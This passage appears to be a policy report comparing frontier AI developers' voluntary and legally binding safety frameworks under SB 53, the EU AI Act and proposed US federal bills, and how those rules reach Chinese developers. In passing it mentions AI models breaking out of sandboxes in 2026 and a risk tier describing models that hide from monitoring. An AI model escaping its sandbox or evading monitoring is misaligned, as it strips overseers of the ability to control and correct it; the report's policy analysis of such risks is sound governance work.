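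The 30-day deadline for justifying a material modification had passed before Zhu's paper appeared in September. That doesn't establish a breach, and Zhu doesn't allege one. Zhu counts changes to individual commitments, while the law refers to a modification of the framework as a whole. xAI might also have published an explanation that Zhu missed, or its 2025 revenue might have been too low for the duty to apply.

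### OpenAI's second document

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with two laws. In California, it is the framework that SB 53 requires the company to publish and follow. In Europe, it is the public summary of the longer safety framework that the Code of Practice requires. OpenAI writes that the document meets baseline legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework continues to define the company's own approach, including where that approach goes beyond the law.

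The new document contains no competitor clause. This may not be a success for the law, because OpenAI still has the clause in its voluntary policy and can use it there without changing the legal document.

Suppose a rival releases an unprotected model that can help a novice make a pathogen, and OpenAI responds by ending human review of suspicious biological questions while keeping its automatic filter. Section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework would require OpenAI to announce the change and share information showing that it was still more protective than the rival. If OpenAI did neither, it would be breaking a voluntary policy, and SB 53 has no penalty for that.

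Under the legal document, OpenAI must reduce the remaining risk to "acceptable levels" and record why it considers the risk acceptable. If it decided the risk was still acceptable without human review, it would not have to amend the document, so the 30-day rule would not apply.

OpenAI makes that decision itself, and it does not define "acceptable" with a number. This is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it assessed below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because developers used words such as "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

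Because the legal document omits the competitor clause, OpenAI has no explicit legal permission to lower its safety requirements to match a careless rival, but it may therefore not need one. The omission also means that the conditions in section 4.3 are not legal duties. They would have been if OpenAI had made the Preparedness Framework its framework under SB 53.

SB 53 still offers some protection because it bans misleading statements, so OpenAI would take a legal risk if it claimed to meet the conditions in section 4.3 while secretly ignoring them. The attorney general might also argue that the voluntary policy is part of the legal framework, since OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices. But OpenAI names only the newer document as its framework under California law.

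Rivals could also influence how OpenAI applies the legal document. The company lists market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for its risk assessments, but doesn't explain how much weight it gives them. In Europe, the longer version goes to the AI Office, so the public can't rule out that it contains a competitor clause.

The legal document is firmer on biological and chemical weapons, because OpenAI copied its fixed 2021 baseline into the threshold for helping novices. To compare its models with today's tools instead, OpenAI would have to publish the amended framework and justify the change.

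### Security, pausing and critical capabilities

OpenAI's two documents differ most in what happens when a model becomes very dangerous.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | A list of required practices for High models, and a stricter standard for Critical ones | Encryption, access controls, monitoring and staff screening, with no stricter standard for more dangerous models |
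| Pausing | OpenAI halts development of a Critical model until it has specified sufficient safeguards | OpenAI does not release a model while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
| Critical capabilities | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, with safeguards required during development | Similar top tiers for weapons and cyberattacks, but no separate tier for AI research and no specific safeguards for any tier |

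OpenAI's legal document covers security in about as much detail as its voluntary one, at least for today's models. In it, OpenAI states that unreleased weights are encrypted and that models run in sandboxes, closed computing environments with restricted access to outside networks. OpenAI must now follow the framework containing these statements by law, and an attorney general might want to test them after the break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026. But a sandbox failure would not necessarily mean that OpenAI had broken its commitment, because it describes the control without guaranteeing that it will work.

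The difference on pausing is larger. In the legal document, OpenAI writes that it may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't promise to stop if the risk is unacceptable. The EU's Code requires developers to stop in that case, and OpenAI signed it, so the Commission could still object. California could not, because it can enforce only what OpenAI wrote.

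OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks. Astra presumably belongs in the top legal tier too, because the two tiers are worded almost identically, but the legal document sets out no particular safeguard for that tier.

The voluntary policy is also more precise about AI that improves itself. One sign of a Critical model is that, for several months, it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI's legal document has no equivalent number and mentions self-improvement under loss of control, where the top tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts and can hide from monitoring.

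In other respects, the legal document covers more. It includes large-scale manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework, but sets no tiers for it. It also adopts the scale of harm in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes much smaller disasters than the voluntary policy does. The laws have thus made OpenAI address more kinds of harm, but its firmest promises are still voluntary.

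One would expect this division when a company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the legal document, while the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the voluntary policy, which fits that explanation. The misalignment safeguards at issue in the Midas Project's complaint have no direct equivalent in the legal document, so a similar complaint would be harder to bring today. OpenAI may have had other reasons for writing a separate document, such as combining its Californian and European obligations.

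### Anthropic's two documents

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 would prevent developers from abandoning commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, citing competition. This was consistent with its earlier statement, which was about transparency practices, because it announced the withdrawal openly. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify the withdrawal, since the pause commitment was in its voluntary policy.

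The law would probably have changed little even if Anthropic had made the Responsible Scaling Policy its legal framework, because Anthropic published the new version and its reasons for the change immediately.

The earlier policy was also less absolute than many readers thought. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures. So even before the rewrite, Anthropic had a competitor clause much like OpenAI's. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but came to see it more positively, partly because Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place.

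Anthropic announced the February rewrite openly, but by Zhu's count its explanation didn't clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes. One of the 58 removed a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's compliance framework has also changed, sometimes soon after its voluntary policy did. Anthropic revised the framework's risk tiers in all four areas of systemic risk on 2 March, six days after its rewritten voluntary policy took effect. In June it changed the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. On 24 July it changed the automated-research threshold again to match version 3.4 of the voluntary policy, from two weeks earlier.

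The July change is the clearest sign that the voluntary policy can determine what the legal one says. According to the changelog entry, the company adopted the new threshold to align with its voluntary policy. If that reason also serves as the justification SB 53 requires, a company can rewrite its voluntary policy for any reason and then cite the new version to justify changing its legal duties.

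Outsiders can't easily tell whether these changes made the compliance framework stricter or looser. Anthropic's changelog lists the revisions, but Zhu found that the company had removed the three earlier versions from the site where it hosts the document.

Anthropic moved its most ambitious security standard, which would protect model weights against theft by states, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. It also dropped detailed plans for security audits, including tests by renowned outside experts. Zhu found that the closest remaining equivalent is a statement in Anthropic's compliance framework that it regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. That statement is legally enforceable but would be much easier to satisfy than the audit plans.

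Anthropic's compliance framework, like OpenAI's, is broader than its voluntary policy. Williams and Freund note that the February rewrite of the voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. The compliance framework included all of these when Anthropic introduced it in December, and SB 53 counts them among catastrophic risks. The law may have kept these subjects in Anthropic's official commitments after the company dropped them from its own policy.

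### Has the legal floor become a ceiling?

Critics of minimum standards often object that companies treat the minimum as sufficient. A developer that used to do more can then cut back and point to its compliance. This risk may be greater when the minimum is low. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice.

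Microsoft provides the most direct evidence for the objection. Its framework used to require the company to discuss improvements to the document every six months. In February 2026 Microsoft extended the interval to twelve months, the longest that SB 53 and the EU's Code allow, and said in its changelog that it did so "to align with regulatory obligations". But this is a procedural change, and no developer is known to have given the same reason for weakening a safeguard.

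Across twelve revisions by seven developers, Zhu found that 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share was 78% in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards. If the law were leading developers to reduce their commitments to the legal minimum, one would expect the share to rise. These percentages exclude the 173 new commitments the developers added.

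The comparison is weak evidence in either direction. By early December 2026, SB 53 had applied for eleven months, and the Commission had been able to enforce its rules for four. Most of the developers in Zhu's study had revised their frameworks only once since January, so a single unusual revision could change the result. Companies had also known since September 2025 what SB 53 would require, and may have adjusted early. Claude models did much of the coding, including for documents by Anthropic, which makes Claude. No person other than Zhu checked the coding independently.

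Zhu also found that developers failed to clearly identify 67% of material changes in revisions made after SB 53 took effect, compared with 60% before. This does not show that the law's disclosure rule failed, because the later revisions include those to Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the rule doesn't cover.

Individual companies moved in different directions. Before SB 53 took effect, Google DeepMind added a provision to version 3.0 of its framework that let it consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding on releases. In its next revision, after the law took effect, it strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. In 2026, Meta weakened an important commitment by replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models above its high-risk threshold, although it still requires strong evidence that the mitigations work.

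OpenAI's and Anthropic's conduct also counts against the simplest version of the objection. Neither has abandoned its voluntary policy, and the extra monitoring OpenAI has done since August exceeds what the state laws require. Anthropic did lower its commitments soon after SB 53 took effect, but it blamed competitors' conduct, not the new legal minimum. Its explanation is therefore better evidence that SB 53 left the pressure from rivals in place than that the law lowered Anthropic's standards.

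## Proposals for one federal rule in the United States

Some developers have asked for stronger laws, as long as they are national. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October. In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a long draft in June and a narrower bill in July. None of the drafts or bills had become law by early December.

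### One rule for rivals, or one rule for states

A federal law could bind all American developers to the same requirements. It could also replace state laws, which lawyers call preemption. People who ask for "one national rule" often want both, but only the first directly affects the race between developers. OpenAI doesn't lose customers to Anthropic because of California's SB 53, since both have to follow it. If New York required more than California, both would have to comply with that too, unless one was willing to stop operating there.

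The case for replacing state laws therefore rests mostly on cost and consistency. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the July bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told a panel on 1 December that conflicting state requirements burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

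CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general. The three frontier laws apply to only a few very large companies, so replacing them alone would save far less.

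### The June draft and the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June, with four other members from both parties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group immediately criticised it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors turned the draft's core into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and introduced it on 23 July.

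| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish and follow a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations that had over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Developers of such models that, over three years, had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development |
| Outside checks | A licensed organisation audits compliance and assesses whether the framework is adequate | An auditor checks compliance every year; a licensed organisation also assesses adequacy if the developer had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion |
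| Fines | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Who can stop a model | Attorneys general can ask a court to stop violations | The same, and the Secretary of Commerce can issue emergency orders |
| State law displaced | Laws specifically targeting the development of AI models, for three years | Developers' duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with no time limit |

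The details of the June draft come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

The spending test in the FRONTIER Act would close much of the gap that the state laws leave for well-funded developers with little revenue. Such a company would need a framework once its revenue passed $50 million over three years, and even below that it could be fined for failing to publish a safety report with a new model. However, officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training methods let a small company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

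Daily fines also make clear how to count violations, which SB 53 leaves open. The discussion of state penalties compared two companies, with annual revenue of $500 million and $50 billion, and assumed that dropping a promised safeguard raises annual profit by 1% of revenue. Under daily fines, a breach that lasts a year could cost either company up to $365 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected fine is about $91 million, far more than the smaller company's gain of $5 million. The larger company gains $500 million, so it would still profit even if detection were certain, unless a court ordered it to comply.

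### Does the FRONTIER Act limit how dangerous a model can be?

Developers would still write their own frameworks under the bill, and could change them if they published a justification within 30 days. Two provisions go further than state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the law's passage. The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed assessor, independent of the industry, to judge whether their protections are adequate.

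According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill requires developers' frameworks to meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. But the bill's list of what a framework must contain doesn't mention those requirements, and the fines are tied to that part of the bill. A developer could therefore argue that it can't be fined for a framework that falls below the minimum.

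The assessor's report has a similar problem, because the bill lists no fine for rejecting its recommendations. The report must recommend any corrections needed, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The assessor then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does list fines for refusing to hire an assessor, denying it access, failing to respond or misrepresenting the facts. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might create a duty to make the corrections. If not, a developer that rejects the recommendations mainly risks embarrassment, because it must publish a redacted version of the report.

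The assessor's standard is also looser than it may sound. Protections are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model will probably bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. It passes even if a cheap safeguard would halve the risk, because the test only compares total benefits with total risk. A developer whose models become more useful could therefore drop safeguards and still pass.

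Rivals' models could also affect the assessment. In the June draft, help with a weapon counted towards catastrophic risk only if it was "not publicly available", so a developer could have argued that a rival's unprotected chatbot already made such help available. The FRONTIER Act keeps that phrase but adds California's exclusion, which disregards information that the public can find in a source "other than a foundation model". The exclusion would have little purpose if help from a rival's chatbot already counted as publicly available, so the better reading is that it doesn't count, though a developer under pressure would probably argue that it does.

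### Who could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", with the same scale of harm as in SB 53. A first order would need only a preliminary determination and could last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, but courts could not review the first order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. Defying an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance could lead to prison.

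How early the Secretary could act depends on whether "imminent" describes the risk or the disaster. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to be present or impending, but the disaster itself doesn't have to be near. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen today would qualify, even if nobody was known to be trying. A court might find that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost redundant.

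Anthropic's October draft uses the same scale of harm but leaves the decision to a federal judge, who could order a model stopped only if there were an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

There is a good case for involving a judge. An order to halt a frontier model could cost its developer billions, and a government might be tempted to use the power to hurt a company it dislikes or help one it likes. A judge would require evidence. Courts can act within days when necessary, so this step need not be slow if the government has its evidence ready.

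Such a rule may not stop developers from weakening safeguards long before anyone can prove that danger is imminent. Developers usually relax their protections gradually. They shorten a test, accept a slightly higher error rate in a filter, or monitor fewer conversations, and no single step makes a disaster imminent. Suppose a developer can relax its safeguards in ten steps, each worth 2 to it and each adding half a percentage point to the chance of an order that would cost it 200. Each step has an expected cost of 1, so the developer takes all ten, gaining 20 and accepting a 5% chance of an order. The threat of an order would deter it only if each step raised that chance by more than one percentage point.

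With a threat this remote, developers would still have a reason to include a competitor clause. If a rival drops human review of suspicious biological questions and wins customers, a developer that does the same is still far from the point where a judge could intervene. The developer could even cite marginal risk in court, arguing that a halt would prevent nothing because a rival's model could do the same harm.

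The trigger would still limit how far developers could lower their safety requirements. Each would know that its rivals could not openly run a model close to causing a catastrophe, and a cautious company might leave a margin below that point. The size of that margin depends on how much the government can see inside the company. If it can see little, a judge might not hear of a failure until the damage had begun.

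Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter than its draft bill. They call for developers of AI that automates research to be able to argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The draft bill's trigger would instead require someone to show a judge that catastrophe is imminent. Most erosion of safeguards would involve models that nobody can show to be either safe or about to cause a disaster. An emergency rule would therefore need to be combined with requirements that apply earlier. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments could provide these if the Act made their recommendations binding.

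### The dispute over preemption

State legislators have opposed the June draft's freeze most openly. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states warned in a letter that the technology industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signer, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had sponsored a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it next session.

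Fiefia's position is less absolute than the letter suggests. At the December panel he said that states should keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objected to the length of the freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The freeze was the main appeal for industry, because a federal law that lets states add their own requirements gives companies another rule to follow. Schruers said the aim was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". Civil society groups have mostly objected to who would preempt state laws and how strong the federal replacement would be. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued since December 2025 that the president cannot erase state AI laws by executive order. At the panel he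 said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's attempts so far (an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement) is a statute.

The June draft would have temporarily displaced a broad class of state laws. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these could have included the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The July bill would displace less state law, but permanently, and its sponsors say openly that it targets those three laws.

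Its wording could still produce odd results. The clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are all procedural subjects. It does not list bans on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, such as the one in New York's original RAISE Act. A state that passed such a ban might be able to keep it but lose the right to make developers publish a framework. Companies would reply that a state ban conflicts with the federal system of emergency orders.

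The timing of preemption matters more for the race between developers. Preemption would apply as soon as the law took effect, but developers would have a year to publish and follow their federal frameworks. During that year, California might be unable to penalise a developer for abandoning its published safeguards, and the federal government could not yet do so. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", though the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise. Keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin would close the gap.

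On 19 November Trahan released an outline that turns the clause into "floor preemption", so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, and the answer could be mixed, as the July bill shows. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than California's 15 days and the same as New York's. It also counts the theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt, which neither state's law does. On incidents, then, a floor would protect little of what the states have now and would mainly affect laws they have yet to write.

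A federal floor would also preserve the pressure that Anthropic and others say they want, because a state could tighten the rules for all developers at once if the floor proved too weak. Under a federal ceiling, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll cited in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

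The results make Congress less likely to cap how strict state rules can be, but a stronger federal law still wouldn't be easy to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. President Trump, whose White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

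H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and there is no sign of a vote since. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. Besides the floor, her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She had not released its full text by the end of November. The June draft was only a discussion text, and Anthropic's proposal would need a member of Congress to introduce it.

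States may pass laws before Congress does. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and each new state law would give industry another reason to seek federal preemption.

### Agreements without a law

Developers could meanwhile agree among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, but no court can enforce it. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

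Such an agreement changes little in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game an auditor's report could give each developer a reason to trust the others. Unlike most voluntary policies, the accord applies the same arrangements to six companies. But as Gan's model suggests, it does not change the reward for speed.

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further, proposing outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would match it. This is a helpful kind of competitor clause, since one company's stricter practice led a rival to promise the same. Outside evaluation was also the easiest of the three steps to match, because having an evaluator in the building doesn't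 delay a release.

AI developers that coordinate their pace risk violating antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement to restrict output without weighing its benefits. A promise among rivals to postpone their next models for three months would closely resemble such an agreement, and safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids led to dangerous structures. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful.

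Presidential approval would not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for fixing prices, even though the companies said federal officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. Private plaintiffs can also sue for three times their losses, and a customer denied a better model might do so.

Some kinds of cooperation are legally much safer. A company may slow down by itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run, and hope that others follow. Rivals may lobby together for a law. They may usually share research on safeguards if they don't also exchange release dates or prices. The accord's controls and audits are mostly among these safer kinds, since each company applies them to itself and none has to sell less.

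The legally safest agreements are thus the ones that do least to slow development, and Congress could change that in two ways. It could exempt particular kinds of cooperation from antitrust law, as it has for sharing information about cyber threats. The June draft would have extended that exemption to 2035, but the July bill contains nothing similar. Or Congress could set the pace itself, for example by requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, as Amodei recommends, before using a new model to improve the next one. Developers would then not need to agree with one another, so a court would have no private agreement to condemn. Neither House text includes a waiting period.

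## Developers in other countries

A waiting period set by Congress would bind OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States. Several of their rivals are in China. Laws passed by the European Union, California or New York can cover those companies too, but getting a foreign company to comply is harder.

### When a law applies to a foreign developer

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there in the course of business, for money or for free. Under the guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a developer that wants to avoid the Act's requirements must clearly exclude the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company counts as the model's provider and takes on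 the legal duties.

Article 54 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before offering a model there. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must give up the role and tell the AI Office why. Any fine under the model rules falls on the developer, not the representative. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from appointing a representative unless the model has systemic risk.

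New York's RAISE Act covers models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it probably covers a model behind a chatbot open to New Yorkers. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a large enough model, and doesn't limit the term to companies in California. A court would still look for some link to the state, such as users there. States have a good deal of freedom to set conditions on what companies sell to their residents. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

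A foreign developer may also escape these laws because its models are too small. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and used 37 billion parameters to process each one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so V3 took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer Chinese models have probably needed more. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as covered, but California's attorney general can't.

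### Enforcement against a company with no local staff or assets

Fines can have little effect on a company with no assets in the country that fines it. In 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no EU office, €20 million. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. The authority said Clearview had not changed its conduct after the earlier fines, and it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Courts in the EU can enforce such a fine against assets in the EU, but American and Chinese courts don't generally collect penalties for foreign governments.

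Besides fining a developer, the AI Office can demand corrective steps, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes, and the Commission can order a model off the market. If the developer ignored the order, European authorities could pressure the companies between it and its customers, such as app stores, cloud providers and businesses that have built the model into their products. Berlin's data protection commissioner tried this in June 2025, when she reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content because they sent users' data to China.

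American states are in a weaker position. California's attorney general would have to serve a lawsuit on a Chinese developer through China's authorities, which can take many months, and could then win only SB 53's small penalties, not an order to stop a model. A large group such as Alibaba has assets in the United States to lose, but a start-up that reaches Americans only through a website does not.

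### Complying everywhere, complying locally or leaving

A foreign developer that takes a law seriously can apply it to all its customers. OpenAI has done something close to this by writing one Frontier Governance Framework for both California and the EU. In 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights in Europe's new data protection law to its consumer customers worldwide.

Some other companies follow a law only where it applies. In August 2024, after the Irish data protection authority went to court, X agreed to stop using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok. It made no such promise to users elsewhere.

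Other developers leave a market or never enter it. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, after Meta had complained that European regulators were unpredictable. China's Tencent has excluded the EU from its licence for the Hunyuan models. When the Italian data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek later gave binding commitments to Italy's competition authority, which had complained that the company didn't warn users clearly enough about false answers. A company that denies that European law applies to it may therefore still negotiate with European regulators if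 it wants customers there.

Most of these disputes were about personal data, and they began before the EU could enforce its rules on systemic risk. No developer appears to have left a market because of those rules or the state laws. The examples therefore show what companies can do, but not how often safety law would lead them to do it.

A developer can vary some safeguards by country much more easily than others. It could filter biological questions in France and leave them unfiltered in Brazil. But it trains a model once, tests it mostly once, and secures the same weights for everyone. A rival that complies only in Europe would still have to pay for most of the testing and security, and would save mainly on filters and monitoring elsewhere. A rival that leaves Europe avoids all of those costs, but can then compete with covered developers only for customers outside Europe.

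### Chinese developers and the EU AI Office

Chinese developers have had little contact with the AI Office so far. None was among the first signatories of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models in August 2025. A year later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies, but the Commission hasn't named them. According to Mondaq, more than 30 of the recipients had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. If the Chinese companies were in that group, the request may have been their first real exchange with the office.

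Zhang (2026) reports in *欧盟AI法案强制执行 中国大模型企业集体缺席透明度准则签署* that Chinese model developers also stayed out of a separate voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026. Zhang thinks signing could bring them into conflict with Chinese limits on sending the weights of frontier models abroad, while staying out could raise their compliance costs in Europe and leave them with no say in how European rules develop.

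### What Chinese rules require

Chinese developers that Western law doesn't cover still have to obey Chinese law, which is stricter in one respect. Under interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. No state law in the United States requires official clearance of this kind.

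The assessment is mostly about content. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and the violation of others' rights. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of its model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. These figures are more precise than anything in SB 53, but a model could meet them and still give useful advice to someone who wants to make a pathogen.

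The interim measures also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to models that a company uses internally or offers only abroad. A Chinese developer could therefore give foreign users a version with weaker safeguards without violating the measures.

China addresses catastrophic AI risk mainly in guidance. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, discusses the loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends safeguards but isn't binding. China has no comprehensive AI law, although Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

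In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary commitments, organised by an industry association, to test their models for dangers and secure them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had joined Western companies in promising to publish thresholds for severe risks by February 2025 and to hold back a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Zhipu had not published any thresholds by summer 2025.

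The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, manipulation, deception and uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory then tested a range of leading models of the time. None had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Developers such as DeepSeek have no duty to follow the framework.

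On catastrophic risk, Chinese developers are roughly where American developers were before SB 53, with voluntary promises that nobody can enforce. The American promises were more detailed, and outsiders could compare them.

### Do foreign rivals make domestic rules self-defeating?

One view is that strict rules at home give the lead to a less careful country. Cautious companies would lose customers and influence, and the most capable models would come from developers the rules don't cover. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead.

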